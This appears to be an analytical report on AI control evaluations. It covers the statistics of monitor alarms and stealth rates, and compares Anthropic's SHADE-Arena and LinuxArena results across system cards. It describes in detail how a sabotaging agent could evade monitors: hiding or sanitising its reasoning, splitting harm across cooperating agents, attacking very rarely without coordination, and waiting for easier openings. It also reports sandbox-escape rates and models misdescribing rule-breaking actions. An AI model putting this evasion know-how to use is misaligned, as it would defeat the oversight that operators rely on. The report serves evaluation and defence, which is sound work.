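Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 trajectories in a month, and 10 of them are hostile. A monitor that detects 60% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 6 hostile trajectories and about 100 honest ones, so about 6% of its alarms would be real. In a test with 100 hostile and 100 honest trajectories, the same monitor would raise 60 real alarms and 1 false one, so about 98% of its alarms would be real.

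In general, if p is the share of trajectories that are hostile, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate,

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

When p is small, F matters more than D. If the monitor detected every attack but its false-positive rate stayed at 1%, only about 9% of alarms would be real. If detection stayed at 60% but the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, about 38% would be real.

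Somebody has to check the alarms. If each takes a reviewer one hour, three different settings would cost the company the following amounts:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 29% | 14 hours |
| 60% | 1% | 6 | 100 | 6% | 106 hours |
| 80% | 20% | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% | 2,006 hours |

The last row is close to a real monitor. In the 2025 experiments, the best monitor Anthropic tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. To detect 80% of the side tasks, it needed a false-positive rate of over 20%, which Anthropic called infeasible for real deployment. The table shows why, since one person would spend roughly a working year reviewing a month of alarms and would find eight attacks.

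A company with one part-time reviewer might do best with the first setting, even though the monitor misses most attacks at that setting. At the third setting, the reviewer would check only a small fraction of the alarms and miss most of the eight real ones. So the best threshold depends on how many reviewers the company can spare, as well as on the monitor.

The table also assumes that the reviewer always gives the right verdict. Anthropic had people read the same SHADE-Arena transcripts as the monitors. They spent more than an hour and a half on them and still did worse than the best monitors. If reviewers recognise only two out of three real attacks, the 6 real alarms in the middle row lead to 4 discoveries, and the effective detection rate is 40%. A stealth rate based on the monitor's score doesn't account for reviewer error, because it counts every flagged attack as caught.

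### How precise is a stealth rate?

Two runs of the same test will give somewhat different stealth rates, partly because the agent may steal the password neatly on one attempt and clumsily on the next. More attempts reduce this variation, but the score will still depend on which tasks the testers happened to build.

If there are T tasks with n attempts at each, the variance of the average stealth rate is roughly

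B/T + W/(T × n).

B is the variance in the true stealth rate across tasks. W is the average variance within a task, where a task with a true rate of r has variance r(1 − r). Extra tasks shrink both terms, while extra attempts increase n and so shrink only the second.

Suppose an attacker has a true stealth rate of 60% on 4 of 24 tasks and 0% on the other 20, for an average of 10%. This is an extreme version of the clustering on SHADE-Arena. B is then 0.05 and W is 0.04. With ten attempts per task, variation between attempts alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the 24 tasks are a sample of all the work an agent might do, the margin is about 9.3 points, nearly as large as the score. Making a hundred attempts per task would reduce it only to 9.0 points, while using four times as many tasks would halve it.

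Anthropic calculates its 95% intervals with a bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws a new set of attempts at random from the recorded attempts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. Anthropic draws only attempts, so its intervals show how much the score might change if it ran the same tasks again, which is the smaller of the two margins in the example. Estimating the larger margin would require drawing whole tasks at random as well.

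The narrower interval is often the right one for comparing two models on the same tasks. An unusually easy task helps both, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. Anthropic compared models on matched tasks in its July LinuxArena results for Opus 5. That luck doesn't cancel out when someone uses 24 tasks to estimate how well a monitor would protect a company whose agents do thousands of kinds of work.

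Bootstraps also handle zeros badly. If the agent never succeeds undetected in ten attempts at a task, every redrawn set contains only failures for that task, and the bootstrap treats its rate as zero. But even a true rate of 26% would produce ten failures about one time in twenty. When most tasks have no stealth successes, as in the example, the top of the interval tends to be too low.

Weighting tasks equally adds some noise because the number of valid attempts varies from task to task. In a 24-task average, one lucky success adds about 0.2 percentage points to the overall score if the task has 20 valid attempts, but about 2 points if it has only 2.

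A reader who knows how many attempts Anthropic excluded for errors can calculate how much those attempts could have changed the reported rate. Suppose 100 attempts include 10 errors and 18 stealth successes. The reported rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%. Without the errors, the rate would have been between 18%, if all 10 attempts had failed, and 28%, if all 10 had succeeded. The bootstrap interval doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it uses only the valid attempts.

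The last source of error raises the score. After its automated search for attack prompts in September, Anthropic tested every model with the standard prompt and every prompt it had found, then reported each model's highest score in each condition. The highest-scoring prompt is likely to be a good one, but chance is also likely to have raised its score.

The size of this effect depends on the number of prompts and the noise in each score. Suppose five prompts are equally good, with a true stealth rate of 10%, and chance typically moves each measured score by 2 points. The best of the five will score about 12.3% on average. An ordinary bootstrap interval around that score will be centred too high because it doesn't account for the other four prompts.

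Searching for prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score may also select instructions that suit the quirks of those tasks and would work less well elsewhere. Anthropic aimed its LinuxArena search at LinuxArena itself. Testers can avoid both problems by searching on one set of tasks and running the winning prompt on another. If they have too few tasks to split, they can rerun the winner on the same tasks and report only the new attempts. This removes the luck from the score but not the prompt's fit to those tasks.

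Choosing the best prompt separately for each condition also makes the conditions harder to compare. If a model scores higher with reasoning off than on, the two scores may come from different prompts, in which case the gap reflects both the prompt and the reasoning setting.

The upward bias makes the estimate more cautious, but the reported score still isn't an upper limit, because the search may have missed a better prompt. A stealth rate also measures only a single attempt, while an agent in real use may have thousands of chances.

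## What have the published tests found?

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on SHADE-Arena in November 2025 and has continued to use the test on later models, publishing results in their system cards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, Anthropic gives the following stealth rates, all with Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor:

| Test | Agent's extended reasoning | Could the monitor read it? | Stealth rate |
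|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Off, low effort or maximum effort | Yes | 16–17% |
| SHADE-Arena | Hidden from the monitor | No | about 25% |
| LinuxArena | On | Yes | about 13% |
| LinuxArena | Off | Yes (any reasoning in its ordinary output) | about 22% |

Mythos 5.1 failed most of the time under every condition. Even when the monitor couldn't read the agent's reasoning, about three in four attempts failed, either because the agent didn't complete the side task or because the monitor caught it. On LinuxArena with extended reasoning, about 87% of attempts failed.

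In July, most stealth successes on SHADE-Arena came from a few tasks. If that is still true, companies whose agents mostly do similar work should expect a stealth success rate well above 17%, and others should expect a lower one.

Anthropic draws 95% intervals on its charts but doesn't give the numbers in the text, and it says only that the number of attempts varied across tasks and models. If it made ten attempts at every SHADE-Arena task, variation between attempts would give a rate of 16.5% a margin of error of up to 4.7 percentage points. With margins that large, a gap of one or two points between two models would not show which is stealthier.

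### How much the agent's reasoning gives away

On SHADE-Arena, hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor raised the stealth rate from 16–17% to about 25%. If the agent had behaved identically in both conditions, letting the monitor read the reasoning would have stopped about a third of the attacks that otherwise succeeded, since (25 − 16.5) / 25 = 34%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic reported results for the best attack prompt in each condition, and the best prompt may have differed between the two.

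Under its best prompt, Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning, even at maximum effort, and its completion and stealth rates barely changed whether extended reasoning was off, at low effort or at maximum effort. A monitor can't gain much from reading so little, so hiding the reasoning is unlikely to produce a gap of eight or nine points under the same prompt. When the reasoning was hidden, a different prompt probably worked best, one under which the model reasoned at length and benefited from the monitor not seeing it.

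In LinuxArena, by contrast, Mythos 5.1 was stealthier without extended reasoning (22%) than with it (13%). The monitor read the agent's full transcript in both settings, so the reasoning may have given it evidence that the commands alone did not. But here too, the two rates may come from different prompts.

Some related evidence suggests that models differ in how much their written reasoning reveals. *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, attributes that model's advantage on SHADE-Arena to its keeping the side task out of its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic measured how well its models control their written reasoning when told to. It gave them difficult exam questions with a simple instruction about the reasoning, such as not mentioning a certain keyword, and counted how often they complied. Mythos 5.1 complied more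 often than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview.

Those are the same two models that led SHADE-Arena when the monitor could read their reasoning. The match is suggestive, but it covers only two models, and avoiding a keyword in an exam answer is much easier than concealing a theft over a long task. Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is harder to monitor.

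### How the older models did in September

Anthropic also ran the September tests on several older Claude models, using the same monitor and attack prompts. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview matched Mythos 5.1 when the monitor could read the reasoning and did slightly better when the monitor couldn't. No other comparison model matched those two when the reasoning was visible.

On LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 had the highest stealth rate of any model Anthropic had released, in both settings. Its rate was 22% with extended reasoning off, but that comparison excludes Claude Mythos 5, which can't run in that setting.

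Anthropic attributes much of the LinuxArena result to the automated search for attack prompts. The search markedly raised the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 5, and Mythos 5.1's rate rose the most. Sonnet 5's rate stayed near zero under every prompt, which could mean that the model refused the side task, failed at it, or did it without hiding it from the monitor.

Of the models that the search helped, Opus 4.8 gained the least. It was also the only one monitored by another copy of itself. This result gives no sign that a model is more lenient when it monitors its own copies.

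Anthropic has tested for that kind of favouritism by asking a Claude model to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it sometimes that Claude produced the transcript and sometimes that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, and the bias was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Opus 4.8, released between those two, evidently showed no clear bias. These results don't rule out shared blind spots between a monitor and an attacker from the same family. Actions the attacker chooses because they seem innocent may also seem innocent to the monitor, even if neither can identify the other.

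### The same model with a different score

Mythos Preview's results are especially useful because Anthropic reported tests of the model in at least two cards. In April, its stealth rate on SHADE-Arena with extended reasoning was about 4–5%, the highest of any model tested at the time (*Section 4b*). In September, it scored 16–17% with its reasoning visible.

Opus 4.6's score reportedly moved in the opposite direction, from 18% in its own card in February 2026 to between 0% and 3% in the April card. Both figures are second-hand, but they fit the rest of the April results, because if Mythos Preview had the highest score at 4–5%, no comparison model can have scored near 18% under the same conditions.

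Setting the cards side by side shows how little they have in common:

| Card | Model | Test | Monitor | Stealth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | SHADE-Arena | Modelled on an internal coding monitor | 18% (second-hand) |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | SHADE-Arena | Earlier than Opus 4.8 | 0–3% (second-hand) |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | SHADE-Arena | Earlier than Opus 4.8 | 4–5% (second-hand) |
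| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Minimal-LinuxBench | Scored without reasoning first | 11.4% (second-hand) |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Minimal-LinuxBench | Reasoned before scoring | 2.7% (second-hand) |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | LinuxArena | Opus 4.6 | below 1% |
| September 2026 | Mythos Preview | SHADE-Arena | Opus 4.8 | 16–17% |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | SHADE-Arena | Opus 4.8 | 16–17% |
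| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | LinuxArena | Opus 4.8 | 13% or 22% |

The SHADE-Arena score reported for each new Anthropic model in its own card was 18% in February, 4–5% in April and 16–17% in September. Taken alone, these scores would make it look as if Anthropic's models had become much worse at hiding in the spring and recovered over the summer.

For April to September, the Mythos Preview results show where the rise came from. Taking the middle of each range, the newest model's score went up by 12 points:

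16.5 (Mythos 5.1 in September) − 4.5 (Mythos Preview in April) = 12.

But Mythos Preview's score rose by the same 12 points over the same period, although the model itself had not changed. When both models took the same test in September, the difference between their scores was about zero. Nearly all of the apparent rise therefore came from changes to the test. If the figures are right, the drop in Opus 4.6's score must also be mostly due to the test, since it is too large to be chance unless Anthropic made very few attempts.

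### What changed between the cards

Anthropic upgraded the monitor to Opus 4.8 for September. The April monitor must have been a different model, because Opus 4.8 came out on May 28. A more capable monitor should catch more attacks, which would have lowered the September rates.

So something else raised the scores, and the obvious candidate is the effort put into the attack. In April, Anthropic tried prompts written for SHADE-Arena, which did not transfer well to its Linux test. In September, it searched automatically for effective prompts, ran a separate search for LinuxArena, and reported each model's best result. Putting more effort into the attack raises the score, and so does picking the best of several results.

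Anthropic may also have set the new monitor's threshold to flag fewer trajectories, which would raise the stealth rate even if the attacks hadn't improved. Readers can't check this because the September results don't include a false-positive rate. The prompt search is the more likely cause, since Anthropic credits it with much of the LinuxArena result, but nobody outside the company can say how much the search, the new monitor and the threshold each contributed to the 12-point difference.

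Changes to the tasks are a smaller concern on SHADE-Arena, where Anthropic describes the set-up as consistent with earlier cards apart from the monitor. They are a large concern on Linux, where the April test was Minimal-LinuxBench and the September test was LinuxArena. The model, the monitor, the attack prompts and apparently the tasks all changed between Mythos Preview's 2.7% in April and Mythos 5.1's 13% in September, so it is impossible to tell from those two results whether Mythos 5.1 is the stealthier model.

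Comparisons within a single card are more reliable. In April, Mythos Preview's stealth rate on Minimal-LinuxBench fell from 11.4% to 2.7% when the monitor reasoned before scoring. The model and benchmark were the same, so reasoning probably helped the monitor. It may have helped less than the figures suggest if the reasoning monitor also flagged honest work more often.

A single number per model can be misleading, even within one system card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on system cards, describes a mixed result on SHADE-Arena. Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at keeping the side task out of its reasoning, but it did worse in the other two conditions. Which model was stealthier depends on whether the agent reasons before acting and who can read the reasoning.

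Anthropic could make the series easier to interpret by running one older model under both the old and new set-ups each time it changes the test. It partly did this in September by retesting Mythos Preview, which showed that the total had changed. Another run with the April prompts against the new monitor would have shown why.

### Newer models

Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, and Anthropic says in the Opus 5.5 card that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. Its stealth rate could still be lower, because capability at ordinary work is a poor guide to stealth. In July, Opus 5 completed side tasks more often than other recent Opus models, but the monitor still caught nearly all of those tasks. Mythos Preview was five months old in September and still tied for first on SHADE-Arena with reasoning visible.

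Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in tests of coding and computer use without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products. A model that refuses the side task less often completes more side tasks, so its stealth rate can rise even if it is no better at hiding them. Someone comparing Opus 5.5 with an older model would therefore want refusals counted separately.

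Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026. Anthropic presents it as an upgrade in coding, reasoning and vision in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model also shows stronger covert capabilities, though Anthropic does not think they are strong enough to invalidate its argument that the risk is low. An increase is what one would expect after Mythos 5.1, but "stronger" doesn't give a rate. Even a rate would need a comparison model, because Mythos Preview's score swung between April and September.

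Mythos 5.2 was also tested on how often it reaches outside a sandbox, which is a different measure from its stealth rates. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

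Unlike a stealth rate, which measures capability, those figures measure propensity. Going by these accounts, Mythos 5.2 is much less inclined than Mythos 5.1 to leave its sandbox, but better able to act covertly if it tried.

### Who has checked the figures?

Anthropic produced nearly all of these numbers itself. It trained the models under test, adapted the tasks, supplied the monitor, searched for the attack prompts and decided which attempts to exclude as errors. It also ran most of the evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card in-house. The alignment chapter includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

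Outside organizations have contributed to developers' tests. Redwood Research and EquiStamp built the original LinuxArena. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic a prompt for testing how well models control their written reasoning. Earlier Claude models had shown more of this ability with that prompt than with the original prompt. Such help is useful because a developer working alone may stop looking for better attacks too early, but the developer still runs the test and reports the result.

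Outside evaluators also test the models before release, but not necessarily for stealth. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access and five tasks for its capability testing, to find out whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says its summary does not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, so the summary may be sound on research speed but can't confirm a stealth rate. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

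For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security lists the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design as outside testers. According to Mowshowitz, METR worked with an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. An outside control evaluation under the same arrangement would apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use. Testing a stronger early version might make the result more cautious, but a model that is better at research isn't necessarily better at hiding what it does.

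There is still some reason to trust Anthropic's figures. In September it put effort into finding better attacks, the stealth rates went up, and it published them. It also admitted that, of the models it had released, Mythos 5.1 was the stealthiest on LinuxArena. A developer that wanted to look good could easily have put little effort into the attack and reported the low rate that resulted. Publishing the higher rates is good evidence of candour, but it doesn't show that the tasks, the threshold or the exclusions were right, because an honest developer can get those wrong.

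An independent group could check some of this by rerunning the test if it had the attack prompts, the monitor's prompt and threshold, and the tasks, including whatever Anthropic changed in LinuxArena. Without those, readers could still calculate their own intervals and see whether a few tasks accounted for most of the successes if they had each task's completion rate, stealth rate and number of attempts.

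### What other developers disclose

The other large developers appear to publish less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety disclosures of three developers when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's current model. It listed SHADE-Arena results as published for Anthropic and "Not published" for the other two. A developer can run a test without publishing it, so this is evidence of what developers disclose, not of how carefully they test. The comparison is also several model generations old.

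Google drew a similar complaint in late 2025. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's card of about 150 pages with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. By his account, Google often named a test and claimed to have learned from it without giving the result. He also found several cases of this in Anthropic's card. This is one commentator's impression, but a false-positive rate for the September stealth results is similarly hard to find.

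Outsiders can run some safety tests themselves when a developer doesn't publish results. Promptfoo, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, needed only access to GPT-5.2 to measure how often attackers could talk it into breaking its rules. VentureBeat cites Promptfoo's finding that the success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures.

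A control evaluation is harder for an outside group to run. The group could have GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro attempt the SHADE-Arena tasks against a monitor it chose, and the completion rate would be informative, but the stealth rate would apply only to that monitor. To learn whether an attack would get past the safeguards that OpenAI or Google uses on its own agents, the group would need those safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

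## How strong an attacker do the tests assume?

Even a group with full access to a developer's safeguards would have to decide what kind of attacker to test them against. A monitor that stops a careless attacker may fail against a careful one, so readers can learn little from a stealth rate unless they know what the attacker could do and how much help it had. The table lists the six assumptions that matter most. For each, it gives the stricter choice, which is the one that favours the attacker, and the choice Anthropic made for its September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1.

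| Assumption | Stricter choice | September 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The most capable model available, in a version that doesn't refuse | The new model in its finished form |
| Knowledge of the monitor | The agent knows how the monitor works | The agent knows there is a monitor |
| Visibility of reasoning | The monitor can't read it | Readable, except in one SHADE-Arena condition |
| Preparation | A long search for the best attack, or special training | An automated search over attack prompts |
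| Learning from failure | The agent remembers earlier attempts | None reported |
| Accomplices | Other agents help | None reported |

### Skill

Using a more capable model strengthens the attacker, and a developer testing its newest model is usually doing this already. But the developer can still weaken the attacker by accident, because a finished model has been trained to refuse harmful requests. A control evaluation assumes that the model is hostile, and a hostile model wouldn't refuse a chance to attack, so each refusal makes the stealth rate lower than it should be.

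Anthropic's tests use the final version of a model unless the card says otherwise, and the card mentions no other version for SHADE-Arena or LinuxArena. For some automated tests of dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, however, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, one without safeguards, because ordinary models tend to refuse those questions. Using a helpful-only model in a control evaluation would make it stricter, and would be most informative for Sonnet 5, whose stealth rate on LinuxArena stayed near zero under every prompt. If a helpful-only Sonnet 5 also scored near zero, the model probably lacks the skill, whereas a much higher score would mean the final model had been refusing. A helpful-only version may also differ from the final one in other ways, so it would be best to report results for both.

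### Knowledge of the monitor

An attacker might know nothing about the monitor, know only that it exists, or know exactly what it reads and how it decides. In Anthropic's tests, the agent knows that a monitor will judge its work. The monitor judges the whole trajectory, so the agent is an oblivious attacker within a single attempt, meaning that it can't watch its suspicion score rise and change course.

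However, the red team's automated search looks for the prompts with the highest stealth rates, which depend partly on the monitor's verdicts. The prompt it selects can therefore steer the agent toward attacks the monitor misses, even if nobody tells the agent what those are. This makes the September tests stricter than if the red team had written one prompt and never looked at the scores.

A real agent might know less about the monitor than this, because it couldn't run hundreds of trial attacks and see how each one scored. But it might also know more. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) says that the company uses the model internally for work on security and deployment safeguards, and an agent doing that work might come across a description of the monitor. For a company that uses its models this way, the stricter test is to give the attacker the monitor's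 prompt and threshold. Cryptographers similarly assume that the adversary knows the design of the system.

### Visibility of reasoning

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor makes the test stricter. Anthropic did this in one of four conditions on SHADE-Arena and in none on LinuxArena. It usually shows the monitor the reasoning because the monitor would see it in deployment. That is fair, but it also assumes that developers will still be able to read their models' reasoning and that the reasoning will remain useful to the monitor.

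The second of these is less secure than it looks, because Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1's unusually good control over its written reasoning as weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning also leaves things out when nobody has told the model to control it. Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language, and compared the descriptions with what the model had written. In some cases, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the tool's output suggested it had decided beforehand. In others, the model broke a rule and described the action as routine, although it appeared to represent the action internally as wrong. These cases came mostly from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common the mismatch is,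 and the tool's descriptions may themselves be wrong. Anthropic didn't regard the cases as signs of significant misalignment, but they suggest that a monitor can miss a model's decision even if it reads all of the written reasoning.

METR raised a similar concern when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but recommended investigating disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply.

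If a model's reasoning contained nothing that helped the monitor detect an attack, the stealth rate with visible reasoning would rise to roughly the rate with hidden reasoning. For Mythos 5.1 on SHADE-Arena, it would rise from 16–17% to about 25%. An operator who doubts that the reasoning will stay informative should plan around the higher figure. Anthropic calls that figure an upper bound, which is right for the effect of hiding the reasoning, but a more skilful or better-prepared attacker could exceed it. LinuxArena, which more closely resembles Anthropic's own use of its models, has no published figure for hidden reasoning.

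### Preparation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and in a control evaluation this makes the safeguards look more effective than they are. Anthropic had this problem in February in a related test of whether Opus 4.6 could time one-off harmful actions well. Mowshowitz reports that the model was "under-elicited" enough to undermine the company's confidence in the result.

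A red team can write attack prompts by hand, but people run out of ideas and patience. An automated search uses software to find and compare prompts, so it can try far more. The search Anthropic ran for its September card substantially raised the LinuxArena stealth rate of every model except Sonnet 5.

Scores improved even for some models that Anthropic had released months earlier. Those models' skill hadn't changed, so their earlier scores had understated what they could do. Readers can't tell by how much, because Anthropic published only each model's best score, not its score with the standard prompt. With both scores, readers could see how much a stealth rate depends on the red team's effort and roughly adjust older results for it.

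Mythos Preview's results give some idea of how large a safety margin might need to be. Its September stealth rate on SHADE-Arena was nearly four times the April rate given in a third party's summary, although better prompts may not account for all of the increase.

The search may also have favoured some models over others. Mythos 5.1 gained the most from it on LinuxArena. If Anthropic ran the search using Mythos 5.1 as the attacker, the prompts would suit that model best, and the older models might have done better with prompts of their own. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the search which model it used. Mythos 5.1's lead over the other models is therefore less certain than its stealth rate.

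Anthropic found in April that prompts that suit one set of tasks may not suit another. This makes the September rates harder to apply to real work, which differs from both tests. An agent that attacked in deployment would have no prompt tailored to its situation, so it might do worse than agents did in the test. But a red team that searched for prompts using the company's actual work might find more effective ones.

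Searching for prompts is also a fairly mild form of preparation, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. A stricter test would be to train a copy of the model to attack and then measure how well it does. This would be expensive, and the developer would have to guard the trained copy carefully. But it would come closer to measuring how stealthy the model could become with practice, which can't be measured with prompts.

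### Learning from failure

In these tests, the agent starts each attempt with no record of how earlier ones went, although the prompt search uses those results to find better prompts for it. A stricter test would let the agent keep a record of its failures, or at least measure how often it succeeds when it can try repeatedly.

Outside attackers can succeed far more often when they get repeated attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports on attacks by the security company Gray Swan on Opus 4.5. In coding environments, the attackers, who adapted as they went, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. When the model was using a computer with extended reasoning on, their success rate stayed at 0%.

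If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the attackers would have succeeded 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 = 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% of the time with a hundred. The actual rates were lower, probably because some targets failed quickly and others resisted however often the attackers tried. Even so, the single-attempt rate badly understates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

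A sabotaging agent differs from these attackers in one important way, which is that failure can expose it. Suppose that each attempt has a 22% chance of succeeding unnoticed, a 58% chance of getting flagged and a 20% chance of coming to nothing. If nobody acts on the flags and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one unnoticed success in ten attempts is 92%. If the operator instead shuts the agent out at the first flag, the chance that it ever succeeds unnoticed, however long it keeps trying, is

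22 / (22 + 58) = 27.5%.

The operator's response to the first alarm therefore matters more here than any plausible improvement in the attacker. This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the alarm as real and that the operator shuts out every copy of the agent, since any remaining copy could continue the attack.

The same formula shows why a low stealth rate can be misleading when the attacker is cautious. Suppose an agent usually does nothing harmful, succeeds unnoticed in 1% of attempts (its stealth rate), and is flagged in another 1%. It has a 50% chance of succeeding before its first flag. Readers need both the stealth rate and the detection rate to recognise such an attacker.

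### Accomplices

In the September tests, one agent faces one monitor. A stricter test would let several agents work together, because harm that looks suspicious in one long record may be harder to see when it is split across several, especially if the monitor reads each record separately. Companies increasingly run many agents at once, so this arrangement is realistic, but the published stealth rates don't cover it.

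The monitor could also help the attacker if it favoured models like itself. Anthropic measured a slight bias of this kind in Mythos 5.1 as a grader, but it would change a verdict only when a trajectory was already very close to the threshold. In that test, however, Anthropic told the grader who had written the transcript and didn't give an attacker and a monitor the chance to cooperate.

Copies of a model could even coordinate without communicating. If each copy attacked very rarely, there might be no attacks in a test before release, but a few would still occur among the enormous number of tasks in deployment. Anthropic tested part of this ability by asking models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the prompt supplied neither a source of randomness nor a procedure for producing it, none of the models tested that way took the action even once in 4,000 samples. With that help,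 Mythos 5.1 took the action, but less than 1% of the time. Anthropic points out that falling short of the target rate isn't reassuring, because a model that acts even more rarely than it intends is harder to catch.

### Is the test a worst case?

There is a good argument that an ordered attack is a conservative test, one that overstates the danger. The red team supplies the motive, and the testers build an achievable harmful goal into the environment, so the model doesn't have to find one. Software tries out attack prompts against the monitor, and the developer reports the one that worked best. A model that turned against its operator on its own would have none of this help. If the monitor stops most of the assisted attacks, it should stop at least as large a share of the unassisted ones.

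The reply is that Anthropic could try only some of the possible prompts, and the best one it found may be far from the best there is. A low stealth rate shows that this attacker usually failed with this preparation, but a better-prepared one might still succeed. On this view, the measured rate is only a lower limit on the rate the model could achieve.

The two claims are compatible. In terms of stealth rates, they amount to

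unassisted attack ≤ attack in the test ≤ best possible attack.

The argument from conservatism supports the first inequality, and the reply supports the second. The second is nearly a matter of logic, because the tested attack is one of the possible attacks. It can fail only by chance, when a lucky run pushes the measured score above the true rate.

The first inequality needs more support. It holds if the model tries as hard when ordered to attack as it would for reasons of its own, if the opportunities in the test are at least as good as those in real work, and if nothing outside the test has prepared the model better than the red team did. Any of these conditions can fail. An agent in deployment can wait for an easier opening than any the testers built. Training can also prepare a model far more thoroughly than a prompt search can. If the monitor's verdicts affected the model's rewards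 in training, the model might get a lot of practice at looking innocent, without anyone intending it.

If an operator is worried that today's model might misbehave without being instructed to, on work like the test tasks, they can reasonably treat the stealth rate as a cautious estimate. That is not safe if someone might deliberately prepare the model to attack, or if the operator plans to keep the same monitor for years, because the gap between the tested attack and the best possible one is then part of the risk.

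Testers can't measure that gap directly, but they can learn something about it from the search. If the best stealth rate stopped rising early and thousands more prompts brought no improvement, more searching of the same kind would probably find little. If the rate was still rising when the testers ran out of time, the true limit could be much higher. A chart of the best rate against the number of prompts tried would let readers see which happened. Even if the line is flat, a different method, such as training the attacker, might raise the rate further.

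### Standing in for a more capable model

Developers usually want to know about the next model as well as the current one, since they will probably keep using similar safeguards. The current model is the best available stand-in for the next one, but it may fail at things its successor can do. Hints about elaborate sabotage often made Anthropic's 2025 attackers do worse, but a more capable model might benefit from them. A test can therefore make a strategy look harmless just because the attacker isn't yet good enough to use it.

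A successor can raise the stealth rate by completing more side tasks or by hiding them better. The first row of this table is Mythos 5.1 on LinuxArena with extended reasoning off, and the other rows are hypothetical:

| Attacker | Side tasks completed | Completed tasks missed by the monitor | Stealth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 50% | 44% | 22% |
| More skilful successor | 67% | 44% | 29% |
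| Successor that hides better | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Successor that does both | 67% | 70% | 47% |

The 67% corresponds to doubling the odds of success, from 1:1 to 2:1. Mowshowitz says that a five-point gain on the capability index Anthropic uses roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task, and that Mythos 5.2 gained nearly that much over Mythos 5.1. The index measures general ability, so it may not accurately predict success at covert side tasks. But even a successor that completed every side task couldn't exceed a stealth rate of 44% unless it also got better at hiding. Most of the possible increase depends on better hiding, so a safety margin that allows only for greater skill would be missing that part.

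Progress is also uneven. In the April update, Anthropic wrote that capabilities had improved more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to the argument that a new model will resemble its well-behaved predecessors. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Its August *Risk Report* lists two related limitations: models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale. A safety margin based on the average improvement between past models would be too small for such a large or sudden increase.

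A newer model can also improve the defence by serving as the monitor. The outcome then depends on how much the attacker improves relative to the monitor. In September the monitor was Opus 4.8, which is older than the attacker, and replacing it with a stronger model might offset some of a successor's gains as an attacker. But a developer that doubts a new model's motives has a reason not to let that model monitor itself, so the monitor may always be somewhat less capable than the attacker.

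A safety margin would have to cover better attacks that the search missed, greater skill, better hiding, and any growth in the gap between attacker and monitor, all together. It would also have to last until the next test. Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, and by Mowshowitz's account Anthropic was already using a further model, Model 4, internally. The margin needs to cover the most capable model with access to the company's systems, which customers may not have seen yet.

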